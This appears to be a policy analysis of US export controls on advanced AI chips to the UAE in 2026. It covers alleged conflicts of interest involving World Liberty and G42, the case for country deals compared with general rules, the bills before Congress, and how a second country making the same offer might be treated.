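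Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, also bought 49 per cent of World Liberty days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026), a California Democrat. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later. Kamlager-Dove, citing press reports, wrote that the Trump family received about $187 million from the deal. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, gave a figure of $263 million for the president himself.

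When BIS issued a rule in July 2026 promising MGX favourable licence reviews, Warren called it a "corrupt deal" and wanted Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to testify alongside Lutnick. A month earlier, she had published a report listing at least ten decisions that benefited the UAE after Emirati money went into World Liberty.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the defence that the president's assets are "in a trust managed by his children". Kessler told a House committee that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family, but did not answer when asked whether Lutnick had. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* pointed out that nothing in the rule shows the Emirati investments influenced the decision.

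That last point proves little, because officials would be unlikely to record such an influence in a published rule. The trust is also a weak safeguard. Two of the president's sons helped found World Liberty, and putting the assets in their care does not stop the president from knowing about or benefiting from them.

The charge of corruption is still unproven. The order of events fits it, but Washington had other reasons to favour the UAE, including the war and the promised investment, and the Biden administration had already made the UAE a Major Defense Partner. The promise to MGX is harder to explain by these reasons, because BIS had just created a procedure through which MGX could apply like any other company.

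If other governments believe that business with the president's family helped Abu Dhabi, some will offer similar business, even if it did not help. Published criteria would make that belief easier to disprove, since officials could show how MGX had met them.

### Large computing sites outside the United States

When the Abu Dhabi campus was announced, an unnamed American official said the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, Just Security reported. At full size, the campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much of its computing power an American cloud company could put in any one country like the UAE. The Gulf deals showed that Washington would accept a much larger concentration abroad.

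Supporters say the deals attract foreign capital and tie important countries to American technology. The case for building in the UAE also depended on speed, but Just Security estimated that before the war the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, only slightly less than the two years typical in the United States.

The war may have reversed even that small advantage. The analysts assumed a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn a lower return than one in America. For Stargate UAE, which Reuters put at $30 billion, this insurance would cost about $150 million a year.

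Another objection is that American companies that can build in the Gulf have less reason to press for faster permits and more electricity at home. In 2025 Just Security suggested making cloud companies keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or releasing chips to the Gulf only as construction at home kept pace. The UAE's matching promise has a similar aim, but no published rule makes further chip shipments depend on progress at the American sites.

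Other countries could copy the Emirati strategy by staying open to China, setting aside land and power, and offering American companies a way to avoid regulation at home. Just Security said this might appeal to governments in South-East Asia, but warned that Washington could respond by pressing them to choose a side. Washington's new licence requirements now allow it to apply that pressure to several of them.

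### Deals compared with general rules

A deal does not always speed up approval. G42 waited 188 days between the Abu Dhabi announcement and its approval, despite the president's support. In March 2026 CSIS surveyed semiconductor and information technology companies about licence delays in 2025. Of those that responded, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days, and a third reported more than 300. More than half said the delays had lost them business. Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but the results suggest that G42's wait was fairly ordinary.

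General rules can take longer to write, especially when many governments have to agree. CSIS found that new or revised controls took three years on average in the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the four multilateral export control regimes. BIS can move much faster alone, and its January and July rules both took effect without public consultation. A well-written general rule saves time later because officials do not have to negotiate the same terms with each country.

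Rules are also usually more predictable, though they can be withdrawn. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months, and the July upgrade could be just as fragile if a later administration dislikes it. The upgrade was also really a deal written as a rule, since a company in Kazakhstan could not learn from it how Kazakhstan might qualify.

Bargaining can give Washington more leverage over one country, because officials can ask for what that country has to offer. No general rule would have produced the UAE's promise of matching data centres. But a control that is part of a bargain is harder to use for its original purpose. According to CSIS, Washington effectively stopped taking export control measures that might affect China after the two countries reached a truce in October 2025. BIS did not restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips until November 2026.

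Gulf governments also gain leverage once the chips arrive. Just Security noted in 2025 that a dissatisfied Gulf government could freeze its payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. A general rule would not remove this risk, but if it limited all buyers, it could reduce how much Washington stood to lose in any one country.

Bargaining is weakest on fairness, because two governments with equally secure data centres can receive different treatment if one has a larger sovereign fund or better contacts. General rules can be unfair too, as countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group complained, and companies can influence how officials write them. Senator Andy Kim said in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had testified to having direct access to shape export rules before Commerce issued them and to sharing drafts with Chinese companies (Lotz and Pantazi,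 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*).

Washington could combine the two methods by publishing minimum security terms for everyone and negotiating only quantities and other commitments. The March 2026 draft came close, with requirements that increased with the size of the purchase. A government that disliked the extra terms could still have bought fewer chips under lighter terms.

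### What Congress could change

Congress gave BIS its powers and can limit them. Warren listed three relevant bills in July 2026, each of which had support from both parties:

- The GAIN AI Act would make companies offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to countries of concern. Warren includes the UAE among these. An earlier version passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but that alone did not make it law.
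- The Chip Security Act would require ways of verifying that chips stay in authorised locations, which would help to detect diversion but not misuse at an approved site. It was moving through Congress in April 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced several other export control bills, as Chatham House reported.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act aims to keep American chips from strengthening China's military and surveillance systems.

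The GAIN AI Act would affect the Gulf model most directly. It would put American buyers first whenever chips were scarce, even if Washington had already promised a partner a certain number of them. A foreign government might then invest less in return, because it could not be sure when its chips would arrive.

Congress could also pass a law that returns the UAE to its old country group, requires countries in Group A:5 to belong to the export control regimes, or makes BIS publish the security terms of its deals. The president must already notify Congress before large arms sales, which gives it a chance to block them, and Congress could create a similar procedure for chips. Any of these laws would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. BIS could reverse the UAE's upgrade much more quickly if a future administration wanted it to.

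Congress can investigate without the president's consent. In August 2026 Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick whether the White House had requested the UAE's upgrade and whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had agreed to it. They also requested the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls. Warren sought the Commerce Department's analysis of the risks, citing reports that the administration had overruled career staff. These records would help show whether BIS had applied a standard that another country could meet.

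Just Security expected scrutiny of the deals to increase if control of Congress changed in the November elections. The Democrats won both houses and can set committee agendas once they take over in January 2027.

Republicans are also uneasy about Commerce's handling of chip controls, though they worry mainly about smuggling to China. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to appear at a hearing on 17 December. Lotz and Pantazi expect senators to ask about reports that Lutnick delayed action on possible smuggling.

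At a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the same day, Scott asked whether the government could trust American companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The question also applies to the Gulf deals, which treat a large American role as a safeguard. There is less sign that the parties agree on the UAE's status, so a bill to track chips or punish smugglers has a better chance than one that singles out Abu Dhabi.

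### A second country with the same offer

Suppose another country offers everything the UAE did. It promises $1.4 trillion of investment, matching data centres and regular audits, and its national AI company commits to becoming American. It has supported the United States in a war but belongs to none of the four export control regimes. It asks to join Group A:5 and to have its main companies put on an approved list.

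The country has no legal right to the status, so Washington could refuse without giving a reason. But U.S. officials would probably want a reason that did not offend a useful partner.

Before July 2026, officials could have pointed to the four regimes. They could still ask the country to join one, and joining would improve its export controls, but they would have to explain why the UAE did not need to. The UAE's support in the war would be a poor explanation, since the country has also fought alongside the United States.

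Ties with China would raise a similar problem. Just Security found no visible new Emirati concessions on China in return for the upgrade. Washington could ask more of the second country, especially if Chinese companies had a larger role there. But if that country had weaker ties to China than the UAE does, it could reasonably ask why it was being treated worse. It could make the same argument about diversion, because Warren describes the UAE as a long-standing hub for moving controlled technology to China and the Middle East.

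Limited chip supply would be a better reason to refuse a country. If five countries each received the 500,000 chips a year reported for the UAE, they would take 2.5 million chips a year, enough for about five gigawatts of data centres. Officials could say that supplying another large partner would make American buyers wait. They have already written a similar test for China, under which exports to the country cannot delay American orders. A refusal on these grounds would not insult the country, and officials could reconsider it when production grew. But it would favour countries that had asked early, and Washington would have to explain why approved buyers in the UAE face no published limit.

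A poor or untested compliance record would also be a sound reason, and officials could ask the country to operate fewer chips for two years first. The closest real case is Saudi Arabia, which has promised almost $1 trillion of investment and signed a defence agreement with Washington. Humain received its first Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, so it has had a year to show it can follow American conditions, much longer than G42 had before BIS put it on the approved list.
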